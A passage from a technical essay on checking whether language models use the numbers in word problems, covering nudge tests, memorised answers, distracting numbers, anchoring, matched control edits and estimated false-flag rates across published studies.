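*DeduCE* (2025) reports a similar balance on problems with changed values, using GPT-4o to classify the mistakes. Calculation errors outnumbered errors of logic or understanding, and a wrong intermediate result often caused errors in later steps. Some of the misunderstandings came from absurd numbers, such as a week with 97 days.

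### How much of the drop comes from bigger numbers?

Another set of variants, GSM-Symbolic, has 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K questions, with new names and numbers. Its creators reported lower accuracy on the variants for many models and took this as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8.

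The variants also had larger numbers than the originals. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When the models wrote short programs to do the arithmetic, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect. With the programs, the drop disappeared for one small model, phi-2, which suggests that it had trouble with the arithmetic rather than with the problems.

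That doesn't show the other twelve models were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a model that gets 85 right has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so a real drop of two or three points could easily go undetected. All the models were also fairly old and had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Stronger models have done well on these variants. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) reported 91.9 per cent for GPT-4o on the full set of 5,000.

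An average like this can hide a few sets of numbers that a model handles badly. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searched for them. It recorded a model's internal state during 200 correct solutions to versions of the same problem, then gave a new version a higher difficulty score the farther the model's state was from those recorded. The search changed one name or number at a time and kept the versions with the highest scores. Accuracy on these fell by up to five times as much as on randomly chosen versions. As the difficulty score rose, the mistakes went from small arithmetic slips to solutions that broke down completely.

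The models were from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, so the size of the drop is already dated. The drop is still a reason not to trust a handful of correct answers too far. A model could answer correctly for ten nudges to neighbouring values and fail on a value outside that range.

### Changed numbers and newer models

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (June 2026), Barker, Lakha and colleagues tried to keep the numbers small and the formula unchanged. In one of their problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. The new version has 30 friends and "a fifth as many", for a total of 30 + 30/5 = 36.

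The problem is awkward for the nudge test. "Half" is an operand, but a program that looks for digits will not find it. Six of the ten nudges to the 48 also produce an odd number, so Natalia's sales in May would not be a whole number of clips. The nudges would still show that the model's answer depends on the 48, but the answers would be a poor guide to whether the model can solve the problem.

Barker and colleagues automated the whole process. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, writes a formula for each problem, and a program checks that the formula gives the original answer. The model then proposes new numbers and lists the phrases that have to change. The program makes the edits and calculates the new answer. They started from problems that GPT-OSS had solved and discarded any new version that failed their checks. On GSM8K this left 732 of 1,885.

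| Per cent correct with new numbers | GSM8K | MAWPS | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 74.2 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 80.6 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

MAWPS and MultiArith contain shorter and more regular problems, and changing their numbers hurts the models' performance only a little. MAWPS was also one of the sources for Stolfo and colleagues' templates, so some of the problems that were hard for the GPT models of 2022 are now easy for open models. On GSM8K, all three models still fail on a noticeable share of problems.

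Barker and colleagues measure each model's drop from a baseline of 100 per cent, which gives 25.8 points for Gemma4, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.2 for GPT-OSS. That baseline is accurate only for GPT-OSS, because the other two models hadn't solved all the original problems. Gemma4 got 1,627 of the 2,000 original GSM8K questions right, so it solved at most 86 per cent of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. Some of its failures therefore probably have nothing to do with the new numbers.

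Even the 12.2 points may be too high. A model that solves a problem once may fail on it the next time with nothing changed, and choosing only problems it has solved hides this. Running the 732 original questions again would show how large the effect is.

Barker and colleagues didn't sort the mistakes into calculation and reasoning errors. Poor arithmetic seems a less likely cause here than it was for Yang and colleagues' models, since the numbers are small. Some failures may come from misread relations such as "a fifth as many". Others may not be model errors. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that a few faulty questions may have passed their checks and that some answers were cut off or hard for the scoring program to read.

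None of these experiments includes the leading closed models of late 2026. In Mohsenvand's tests, several of those models added and multiplied numbers of this size without error, so they would avoid most of the calculation errors that Yang and colleagues counted. That result doesn't show how often such a model would still charge Samantha for only one wash.

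## Numbers the model ignores and numbers that distract it

When the nudge test fails to mark an operand or marks an idle number, the error may be in the model rather than the test. But the test can miss operands even when the model is perfect, so an unmarked operand needs a further check before it counts as a model error.

### Answers from memory

A model may ignore a number in a passage because it relies on what it already knows. In *Exploiting Numerical-Contextual Knowledge to Improve Numerical Reasoning in Question Answering*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2022) argued that models built on BERT, an early language model from Google, rely too much on what they learned about numbers in training and too little on the passage. In one of their examples, John is in his 80s, another person is in her 90s, and the question is whether John is older or younger. The model wrongly answers "older". Their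 explanation is that it mistakes the ages for decades, and someone born in the 1980s is older than someone born in the 1990s.

They also looked up the words in BERT's vocabulary whose vectors are most like those of certain numbers. The closest word to 50 was "1950s", and the closest to 114 were "12th" and "11th". They took these matches as traces of dates. Accuracy on DROP improved when they restricted the words each number could draw on, mainly to names in the same sentence and the number's immediate neighbours.

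In the example about John, the model takes the wrong meaning for the numbers from memory, but it doesn't take the answer from memory. This is a milder problem than ignoring the passage. If we swapped the two ages, a model with this misunderstanding would switch from "older" to "younger", so the test would show that its answer depends on them. The lists of similar words are also limited evidence, because they describe each number's vector before the model has read any passage.

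Memorizing a whole answer, as the model did with the painting's sale, is a bigger problem. In a well-known GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day. If the ducks lay 17 eggs, the answer is 20, and a model that still answers 18 may have memorized the original answer.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* used this idea on 250 GSM8K problems in eleven languages, with three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). For each model and language, the researchers kept only the problems that the model answered correctly at least once in ten tries with its written reasoning left empty. On those problems, a correct answer could come from memory or from a calculation that the model doesn't write down.

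They then changed exactly one number in each problem:

- 0, 1 and 2 went up by one, and other whole numbers by one or two.
- Decimals went up by 0.1 if they were below 1, by 0.5 if they were below 10, and by 1 otherwise.
- Years, fractions and ordinals such as "4th" stayed as they were.

This is very close to a nudge, except that the number always goes up. The table shows the percentage of edited problems on which the model gave the old answer, first without written reasoning and then with it:

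| Language | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31 / 25 | 27 / 16 | 32 / 20 |
| German | 40 / 27 | 33 / 19 | 31 / 18 |
| Spanish | 29 / 21 | 29 / 21 | 29 / 20 |
| French | 34 / 22 | 35 / 20 | 27 / 19 |
| Russian | 36 / 24 | 35 / 19 | 35 / 19 |
| Chinese | 33 / 16 | 29 / 13 | 28 / 19 |
| Bengali | 38 / 21 | 30 / 15 | 32 / 16 |
| Japanese | 51 / 32 | 43 / 28 | 47 / 26 |
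| Thai | 33 / 30 | 29 / 15 | 31 / 18 |
| Swahili | 52 / 19 | 47 / 22 | 37 / 22 |
| Telugu | 40 / 17 | 39 / 12 | 33 / 18 |

These figures overstate how much the models remembered. For about a tenth of the edited problems, the old answer was still correct, which can happen when the edit changes a number the question doesn't use. The researchers estimated this by giving the original and edited problems to a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It gave the same answer to both versions in 4 to 16 per cent of cases. In Japanese the share was 15 or 16 per cent, so faulty edits probably explain part of the high Japanese figures.

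The scoring also allowed ten tries and counted even one repeat of the old answer. With such small edits, an arithmetic error can produce that answer. If Janet has 17 eggs and the model calculates that 9 are left instead of 10, it gives the old answer, 18, without remembering it.

As a control, the researchers had Gemini reword each problem while keeping all its numbers. Without written reasoning, the largest model solved 81 per cent of the reworded problems in English and 83 per cent in Swahili, while the smallest solved 70 and 45 per cent. They take this as evidence that the models don't rely on memorised wording. It's weaker evidence against memorisation in general, because a model could still recognise a problem by its numbers.

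*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes a more direct comparison, which cuts off the model's written reasoning and measures its accuracy on the original problems and on new versions of the same difficulty. In one pair, 6 books at 80 pages to the inch become 5 notebooks at 90 pages to the inch. A model that calculates silently should do about equally well on both versions, so higher accuracy on the originals suggests that it remembers them. *Beyond Compression* (2026) sets up a similar comparison for 100 competition problems, each with three rewordings that keep the answer and three versions with new numbers that change it.

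Names, like numbers, can trigger a model's memory. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the familiar people and places in a document with fictitious ones. All nine models tested did significantly worse on questions whose answers change with the replacement. Accuracy on arithmetic questions fell significantly for six of them, by 4.7 to 7.2 per cent. Only three of the nine did significantly worse overall on questions whose answers stay the same. We would expect this difference if the models sometimes answered from memory, because a remembered answer is still correct when the replacement doesn't change it.

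### Claims with an altered number

Fact-checking is another task where a model ought to notice a changed number. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) gave models real claims, along with evidence gathered by fact-checkers, and asked whether each claim was true. They then altered a number in the true claims, but not the evidence, so that the correct verdict became "false". A model that ignores the number will still call the altered claim true. In their illustration, the evidence gives a company's revenue as 5,000,000 dollars, and the altered claim gives it as fifty million.

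The table shows how each model's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the model received instructions but no worked examples:

| Edit to a true claim | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (per cent correct) | 87.3 | 84.4 | 80.0 | 85.4 | 76.2 | 82.7 |
| 10 per cent higher, in words | −18.8 | −25.6 | −6.8 | −28.6 | +10.2 | +0.9 |
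| wrong round figure with "about" | +0.3 | −6.1 | +8.8 | −17.2 | +17.4 | +12.6 |
| range that leaves out the true value | −4.9 | −4.0 | +11.5 | −10.4 | +15.9 | +10.4 |
| random number of the same length | +3.8 | +0.2 | +10.6 | −6.5 | +13.1 | +14.0 |
| minus sign before a percentage | −24.6 | −41.2 | −32.9 | −59.9 | −42.8 | −27.8 |
| number hidden behind # signs | −76.5 | −67.9 | −60.8 | −74.1 | −56.4 | −56.9 |

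The paper's abstract puts the largest loss for leading commercial systems at 62 per cent, but its detailed results include larger ones. GPT-4o lost 72.9 points on hidden numbers when the instructions included two worked examples, and Llama 3.3 lost 82.6 points.

The correct verdict is "true" before the edit and "false" after it, so a model that tends to answer "false" scores badly at first and well later. The gains therefore don't mean that an altered number made the task easier. GPT-5 labeled nearly a quarter of the unaltered true claims "false".

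The largest losses are also the weakest evidence that models ignore numbers, because a claim with a hidden number is impossible to check rather than false. Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning of two models and found that the models often treated the # signs as a blank to fill in from the evidence. The models also took minus signs for misplaced hyphens, which is a reasonable guess about a percentage in a news story.

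Adding one example of each kind of edit to the instructions was often enough to change this. Qwen3's accuracy on hidden numbers rose from 16 to 68 per cent, and Gemini's accuracy on minus signs, with reasoning switched on, rose from 59 to 88 per cent. The models were already able to detect the edits. The examples also made Gemini more likely to reject unaltered claims, which lowered its accuracy on those from 72 to 63 per cent.

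Raising a number by 10 per cent is the edit closest to a nudge. After this edit, GPT-4o mini still classified 43 per cent of the claims as true, compared with 21 per cent after a random replacement. Writing the number in words seems to matter little, since changing only the notation barely affected most models. A more likely reason for the higher rate is that the model tolerates small differences. In one case, a model compared a claimed $330,000 with $300,000 in the evidence and dismissed the difference as a minor discrepancy. Because the model had used the number, a tester would be wrong to conclude that it had answered from memory.

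### Irrelevant numbers in the text

By contrast, when an irrelevant number distracts the model, the test marks that number. The correct answer to the football question is 43 + 42 = 85, but suppose a model also adds Kasay's 39-yard kick and gets 124. Nudging the 39 to 40 changes the model's answer to 125, so the test correctly marks the 39 as a number the model's answer depends on.

Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, measured how often added numbers cause models to give wrong answers. They inserted irrelevant sentences into problems from GSM8K and AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems. For example, they might add "He runs 60 meters each sprint" to a problem about renovating a house or, as a control without a number, "He keeps running to exercise." They added from one sentence to twice as many as the original problem contained.

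| Per cent correct | Original | One sentence with numbers | Most sentences, with numbers | Most sentences, without numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: gemma-2-2b-it | 63.5 | 47.5 | 12.0 | 39.6 |
| GSM8K: Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 84.5 | 67.3 | 90.2 |
| GSM8K: GPT-4o | 96.3 | 94.3 | 92.2 | 95.2 |
| GSM8K: OpenAI o3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.9 | 96.7 |
| AIME25: OpenAI o3 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 84.7 |
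| AIME25: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.0 | 44.7 | 38.0 | 43.3 |

The largest loss was 51.55 points, for gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. The four commercial models lost 3 to 4 points on GSM8K and 5 to 10 on AIME25. When the added sentences had no numbers, gemma still lost nearly half as much, and o3 still lost half as much on AIME25, so the extra text itself caused much of the loss. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so a loss of 8 points is two or three problems.

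Sun and colleagues took the sentences with numbers from other GSM8K problems and the ones without from a list of 20 general facts, so the two kinds differed in more than their numbers. A sentence about instalments of $250 looks more like part of a maths problem than a fact about history does. In one reply, o3 correctly worked out that Scotland had 44 unmanned ruined castles, then added up an unrelated payment plan and counted some paintball guns. It used the irrelevant numbers in these extra calculations but not in the one about castles.

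Sun and colleagues also deleted the question from GSM8K problems, and the models still gave the expected answer 20 to 37 per cent of the time. They suspect the models had memorised the problems. Some of these answers could also be good guesses, since the profit is the obvious thing to calculate in a story about buying and renovating a house that has risen in value.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, used a better control. For each misleading clause, they wrote a neutral one of the same length that contained the same numbers but was irrelevant to the calculation. Llama 3.3 70B solved the neutral version and failed the misleading one in 346 cases. The digits alone can't explain these failures, because both versions contained them.

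To find where the failure began, the researchers copied the model's internal state for the neutral problem into its run on the misleading one, one layer at a time. Copying at any layer up to the 22nd of 80 fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by the 36th layer it had almost no effect. The numbers' values don't reach the position where the model writes its answer until around the 40th layer, so the model had selected the wrong operations before applying them to the numbers.

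Qu and Gomes then selected 134 attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens) because they worked against the misleading clause. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51 per cent of the failures, compared with 19 per cent for a similar number of heads chosen at random from other layers.

If the wrong plan includes an extra addition, the irrelevant number becomes an operand and the nudge test marks it. But Sun and colleagues also describe replies in which irrelevant numbers led the model to discard useful information. Nudging the irrelevant number may then leave the answer unchanged, because the model never uses its value in the calculation, and the test will miss the distraction.

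### Estimates that drift towards a number

A number can also affect an answer without entering any calculation. Psychologists call this anchoring in people, whose estimates shift towards an arbitrary figure they saw earlier. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They asked for facts such as the area of Sapporo after showing the model the areas of other places, such as 131 for Anaheim and 135 for Gdynia.

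The model's answer might resemble the examples simply because the true answer does. To allow for this, they calculated a partial correlation. With O for the model's answers, R for the average of the example answers and A for the true answers,

r(O, R | A) = [ r(O, R) − r(O, A) · r(R, A) ] / √[ (1 − r(O, A)²) · (1 − r(R, A)²) ]

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between rankings. Suppose r(O, R) is 0.4, which looks like a pull towards the examples. If r(O, A) is 0.8 and r(R, A) is 0.5, the top of the fraction is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, and the apparent pull disappears. If the examples are unrelated to the true answers, r(R, A) is 0 and the result is 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67.

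The pull remained after this adjustment. It grew with more examples and was stronger in the smaller models. Takagi and colleagues also trained a probe to read the size of the number the model represented internally at the end of the question, and that size shifted towards the examples too. In larger models the internal shift had less influence on the final answer, which suggests that later processing partly corrects it. The researchers tested only remembered facts, so the result may not apply to sums.

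*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) measures anchoring in a way that separates a justified pull from an unjustified one. Each question comes with a high or a low number, which the prompt describes either as the output of a random-number generator or as coming from a reliable reference source. The anchoring index is

AI = [ ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number) ] / [ ln(high number) − ln(low number) ]

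An index of 0 means the number had no influence, and an index of 1 means the estimate moved in full proportion to the number. Suppose the numbers are 100 and 400. If random numbers move a model's estimate from 200 to 220, the index is ln 1.1 / ln 4 ≈ 0.07. If the same numbers from a reliable source move it from 150 to 300, the index is ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. The difference, 0.43, measures how well the model distinguishes useful numbers from useless ones.

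An ordinary nudge is a poor way to detect anchoring. If the anchoring index is 0.07, raising the number from 100 to 105 moves an estimate of 200 by less than one. To test for anchoring, a tester has to change the number by a large factor and measure how far the estimate moves.

Anchoring also seems to depend on how sure the model is. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which confidently wrong models resisted anchors, while accurate but unsure models shifted toward them. Longer reasoning didn't reduce anchoring in the seven models tested for *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026). Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced it slightly on all five test questions, but with so few questions the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

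The evidence on the newest models is less specific. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models elementary tasks in groups of four close variants, with four tries at each variant. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of single tries right, and got all sixteen tries in a group right 85.8 per cent of the time on average. If every try had the same independent 97 per cent chance of success, that second figure would be about 61 per cent, so the errors must cluster on particular tasks. Most of the errors across the 18 models involved images, and the tasks weren't designed around irrelevant numbers, so the results can't show how easily such numbers distract these models. They do suggest that a strong model can fail repeatedly on one question while getting nearly all the others right.

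### Checking whether the model or the test is at fault

When the test leaves an operand unmarked, the tester should first work out whether the nudge changes the correct answer. If it doesn't, the test is at fault and the tester needs a larger change. The painting that sold for $16.3 million, $4.3 million above its high estimate of $12 million, shows how to continue from there. This is how three models would answer, in millions of dollars:

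| What the model does | Original price, 16.3 | Nudged to 16.4 | Changed to 26.3 | Invented names, price 16.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtracts | 4.3 | 4.4 | 14.3 | 4.4 |
| subtracts, then rounds to the nearest million | 4 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| remembers the sale | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

The larger change shows whether the model is rounding or answering from memory. Replacing the real names with invented ones, in both the passage and the question, then shows whether the model can use the price when it can't recall the sale. If the answer still doesn't change, the model may be taking the figure from another mention in the passage, or may be unable to do the subtraction.

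The tester can also ask the question without the passage. A correct answer shows that the model has memorized information about the sale, but not that it used this information when it had the passage. The edited prices are better evidence because they make the passage conflict with what the model memorized.

When the test flags a number that the question doesn't need, the tester should repeat the runs to rule out random changes in the answer, then check how the answer changes with the number. In the football example, if changing the unneeded 39 to 38, 40 and 41 gives totals of 123, 125 and 126, the model is adding that kick. If the answer changes only when the new value is impossible, such as a negative number of interceptions, the edit itself is the more likely cause.

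To find out whether the number or its description distracted the model, the tester can move the 39 into an unrelated sentence, such as one about a spectator in seat 39. If the model now answers 85, it was responding to the description of another field goal. An answer that stays at 124 means the model is adding numbers largely regardless of what they mean.

Deleting the whole sentence about the 39-yard kick is worth trying even when the test hasn't marked the 39. If the model's wrong answer then changes to 85, and deleting other irrelevant sentences doesn't have the same effect, the sentence was distracting the model even though the 39 wasn't part of the sum.

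## How often answers change after edits that should not matter

Some models often change their answer after a small edit of any kind, even one that keeps the meaning. So if an answer changes when a number is nudged, the change may have nothing to do with the number's value.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender has no bearing on the diagnosis and swapped the gender, changing "he" to "she" and "male" to "female". An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9 per cent of the questions. When they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence instead, the model changed its answer on 14.1 per cent. The difference is about seven questions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.272), so the 14.9 per cent figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

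A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4 per cent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 per cent after the paraphrase. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so gender seems to have had some effect of its own, but one much smaller than the full 7.4 per cent.

Changing a patient's gender in a text always changes the wording too, and the model may be reacting to the new wording. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that makes several changes at once. Nudging a number is also a compound treatment. Turning a 39-yard kick into a 40-yard kick changes its length, but it also replaces a token and introduces a round number. A control edit shows how many flips to expect from a change in wording alone.

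### A control edit of the same size

Larger edits change more answers. When Yang and colleagues had 5 per cent of the tokens in a set of medical cases paraphrased, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6 per cent of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. With 60 per cent of the tokens paraphrased, it changed 14 per cent.

They therefore asked GPT-5.2 for paraphrases that each changed the same share of tokens as the gender swap they were compared with, to within half a percentage point. If it failed after 50 attempts, they used the closest version that didn't change more than the swap did. In one case, a 28-year-old woman writes that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the message's 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changes one, describing the ache as "fairly intense" instead of "somewhat intense".

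A nudge usually changes only a token or two, so its control edit should be just as small. Rewriting the whole passage would change the answer more often, which could make a nudge that matters seem to have no more effect than the control.

The statistical test compares each question with itself, because some questions are more fragile than others. If dᵢ is how far the output for question i moves after the gender swap, and bᵢ is how far it moves after the paraphrase, the test looks at

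Δᵢ = dᵢ − bᵢ

and asks whether the average is above zero. A question whose answer shifts after any edit has a large dᵢ and a large bᵢ, which largely cancel out.

The p-value for the difference in flip rates comes from a bootstrap. A program draws 919 questions at random from the original 919, allowing repeats, and calculates the flip rates for the gender swap and the paraphrase on that draw. It does this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the gender swap caused no more flips than the paraphrase, which was about 27 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model.

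### Effects that flip rates miss

The same comparison changed the conclusions of an earlier study. MedPerturb, which introduced a set of 100 medical cases, had reported that changes of gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues compared four of these edits with matched paraphrases, using three questions per case, two Llama models and five measures of change. Only 5 of the 120 tests remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. All five involved the smaller model and an edit that added expressive language, such as exclamations. Even these results are slightly doubtful, because the expressive edits were often so long that the matched paraphrases changed less text.

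The test can detect a strong effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender changed 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers and 96 per cent of the larger one's. The researchers also tried one nudge, raising the patient's age by a year while asking the same question. It had no clear effect, as only one of the five measures just reached significance on the smaller model (p = 0.046) and none did on the larger.

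Two Qwen models showed gender bias when classifying the people in a collection of short biographies as professors or nurses. Rewriting a biography to be about a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Yet on the main set of 4,472 biographies, gender swaps changed the answer less than 1 percentage point more often than paraphrases did. The models usually gave one profession such high odds that a shift of this size rarely changed the answer.

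Measures based on probabilities can detect such shifts. One of them, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the model's probabilities before an edit, P, with those afterwards, Q, through their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

The divergence is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer doesn't flip, but the divergence is about 0.02. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the divergence still clearly detected the bias in the smaller Qwen model, while the flip rate did not (p = 0.093).

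Neither measure records the direction of a change, which can matter a lot. In another reanalysis, covering 70 decisions about people, changing the person's race from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average in the larger Llama model. This effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase. But the test compared only the size of the changes, so it could not distinguish a consistent push towards "yes" from the effect of paraphrases, which probably push some answers towards "yes" and others towards "no".

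A particular advantage of nudging numbers is that we can predict how the answer should change. Raising the 42 in 43 + 42 by one should change the answer from 85 to 86, while there is no reason to expect 86 after a paraphrase.

### Writing the same number in another form

The closest control for a nudge keeps the number's value but changes how it is written, for example from 39 to "thirty-nine" or 39.0. It edits the same part of the passage as the nudge without changing the correct answer.

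Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering*, tried both forms on models of the period. They used questions from DROP and ASDiv-a, a set of short word problems:

| Model and dataset | Per cent correct originally | Change with numbers in words | Change with ".0" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, DROP | 49.4 | −10.6 | −7.7 |
| BART, DROP | 50.4 | −14.7 | −11.1 |
| T5, ASDiv-a | 73.0 | −18.9 | −11.5 |
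| BART, ASDiv-a | 73.0 | −27.1 | −15.6 |
| GPT-2, ASDiv-a | 45.1 | −12.3 | −10.7 |
| Graph2Tree, ASDiv-a | 68.6 | −7.4 | +1.1 |

In one problem, a mailman divides 192 pieces of junk mail among 4 blocks. T5 correctly wrote 192 / 4, but when the numbers were spelled out as words, it wrote 92 / 4. Graph2Tree replaces numbers with placeholders before it processes the text, which explains why the extra ".0" did not hurt its performance. The ASDiv-a figures are rough because the test set had only 122 problems.

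Much of the loss in performance came from unfamiliar number formats. When Xu and colleagues also trained the models on the rewritten numbers, T5's losses on DROP disappeared and BART's shrank to less than 2 points.

A loss of accuracy isn't the same as a flip rate, but it sets limits on one. If a model is right on a share a of the questions before an edit and a share b afterwards, then

|a − b| ≤ flip rate ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b).

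The lower limit holds because a correct answer can't become wrong without changing, so BART's losses on DROP mean that at least 11 to 15 per cent of its answers changed. The upper limit holds because two correct answers to the same question are the same answer.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, found much higher rates. They made 336 pairs of GSM8K problems that differed only in number format, such as "$5" and "5 dollars", and 341 pairs that differed only in people's names. They counted a flip only when the model was right on the original and wrong on the edited version, so their rates exclude changes from wrong to right and from one wrong answer to another.

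| Model | Number format changed | Names changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.8% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 18.2% |

The rates for number formats are too high to be random variation. If a model has a probability q of solving a problem on each try, the probability that it is right the first time and wrong the second is q(1 − q), which is at most 25 per cent. Either the new format made the problems much harder or it affected the scoring. For example, a model given "5 dollars" might answer in a form the scoring program doesn't recognise.

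*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) reports an example of this kind of scoring problem. Atta-Duncan wrote the numbers in 3,600 simple problems in several equivalent forms. When the problems used scientific notation, the scoring program marked as correct only 1.7 per cent of the answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, because it couldn't read answers such as "1.494 x 10^4". Once the program accepted this notation, the score rose to 98.8 per cent.

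With that corrected, most of the other forms did little harm:

| Per cent correct | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small whole numbers in words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Decimals as percentages | 98.8 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 91.4 |
| Decimals as fractions | 91.5 | 92.8 | 99.5 | 87.4 |
| Quantities in smaller units | 99.8 | 99.7 | 97.1 | 69.9 |

Mistral got the units wrong when given 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, answering "3630 meters" instead of 36.3. Converting units adds a step to the problem, so a change of units is a poor control for a nudge.

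Accuracy can also stay almost the same when an edit changes many answers. When decimals were written as percentages, Mistral's accuracy fell only from 91.6 to 91.4 per cent. But it solved 44 of the 1,000 problems only in the original form and another 42 only in the new one, so at least 8.6 per cent of its answers changed.

Number words look like the safest choice, although Atta-Duncan tested them only from two to twelve, in one type of problem. A visitor figure of 26,861,095 is much harder to read in words. The new form should also be about as familiar as the old one, because almost no nudge would stand out against a control that makes the problem much harder. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, wrote arithmetic problems in the digits of 20 other scripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could translate about nine in ten of a sample of such numbers into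 ordinary digits, yet their accuracy on the arithmetic fell by roughly 66 to 87 per cent on average.

Stronger models seem to be much less fragile. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, edited 100 GSM8K problems in thousands of ways, keeping the numbers the same. The table shows accuracy, weighted after the edits to count the most heavily edited versions more:

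| Per cent correct | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrased | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| With typing errors | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Different layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |

The upper limit above implies that at most roughly 3 to 6 per cent of o4-mini's answers changed after these edits. About a quarter of Phi4-mini's answers must have changed after typing errors, but paraphrases lowered its accuracy by only 4 points, so the choice of control matters more for a weak model. Golsefid asked each original question three times but reports only the average accuracy, not how often the three answers differed.

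### How many false flags to expect

These rates make it possible to estimate how often the ten-nudge rule marks an irrelevant number, taking the version that requires three changed answers in ten. If each nudge to such a number flips the answer with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of a false flag is

1 − [ (1 − q)¹⁰ + 10q(1 − q)⁹ + 45q²(1 − q)⁸ ].

The three terms in the brackets are the chances of no flips, one flip and two flips. For q = 0.15 they are 0.197, 0.347 and 0.276, which leaves a chance of 0.18 for three or more flips.

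| Chance of a flip per nudge | Chance of a false flag | Expected false flags among 18 irrelevant numbers | Flips needed to keep the chance near 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 18% | 3.2 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 62% | 11.1 | 7 |

The rule works well for a model like o4-mini, whose answers rarely change, but it looks much less safe for the models of 2022. Their accuracy losses suggest a rate near 0.15, although Xu and colleagues rewrote every number in a question at once, whereas a nudge changes only one.

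Raising the threshold has little effect on detecting the operands of a sum that the model adds correctly. It is more likely to miss a number when only a few nudges can change the correct answer. For example, only four of the ten nudges to 1517, the year of King Charles's journey to Castile, changed the answer, so a threshold of five would miss that number.

If the tester counts distinct answers instead of flips, the number of false flags depends on how much the wrong answers vary. If the model always switches to the same wrong answer, there are never more than two distinct answers, so the rule produces no false flags. If every flip produces a new wrong answer, two flips are enough for a false flag, and the chances in the table rise to 9, 46 and 85 per cent.

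### Why the flips are probably not independent

The calculation assumes that every nudge has the same chance of causing a flip, but a nudge is much more likely to flip the answers to some questions than to others. For each medical case, Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to the original text and ten to an edited version. All 20 answers agreed in 20 to 93 of the 100 cases, depending on the model, question and edit.

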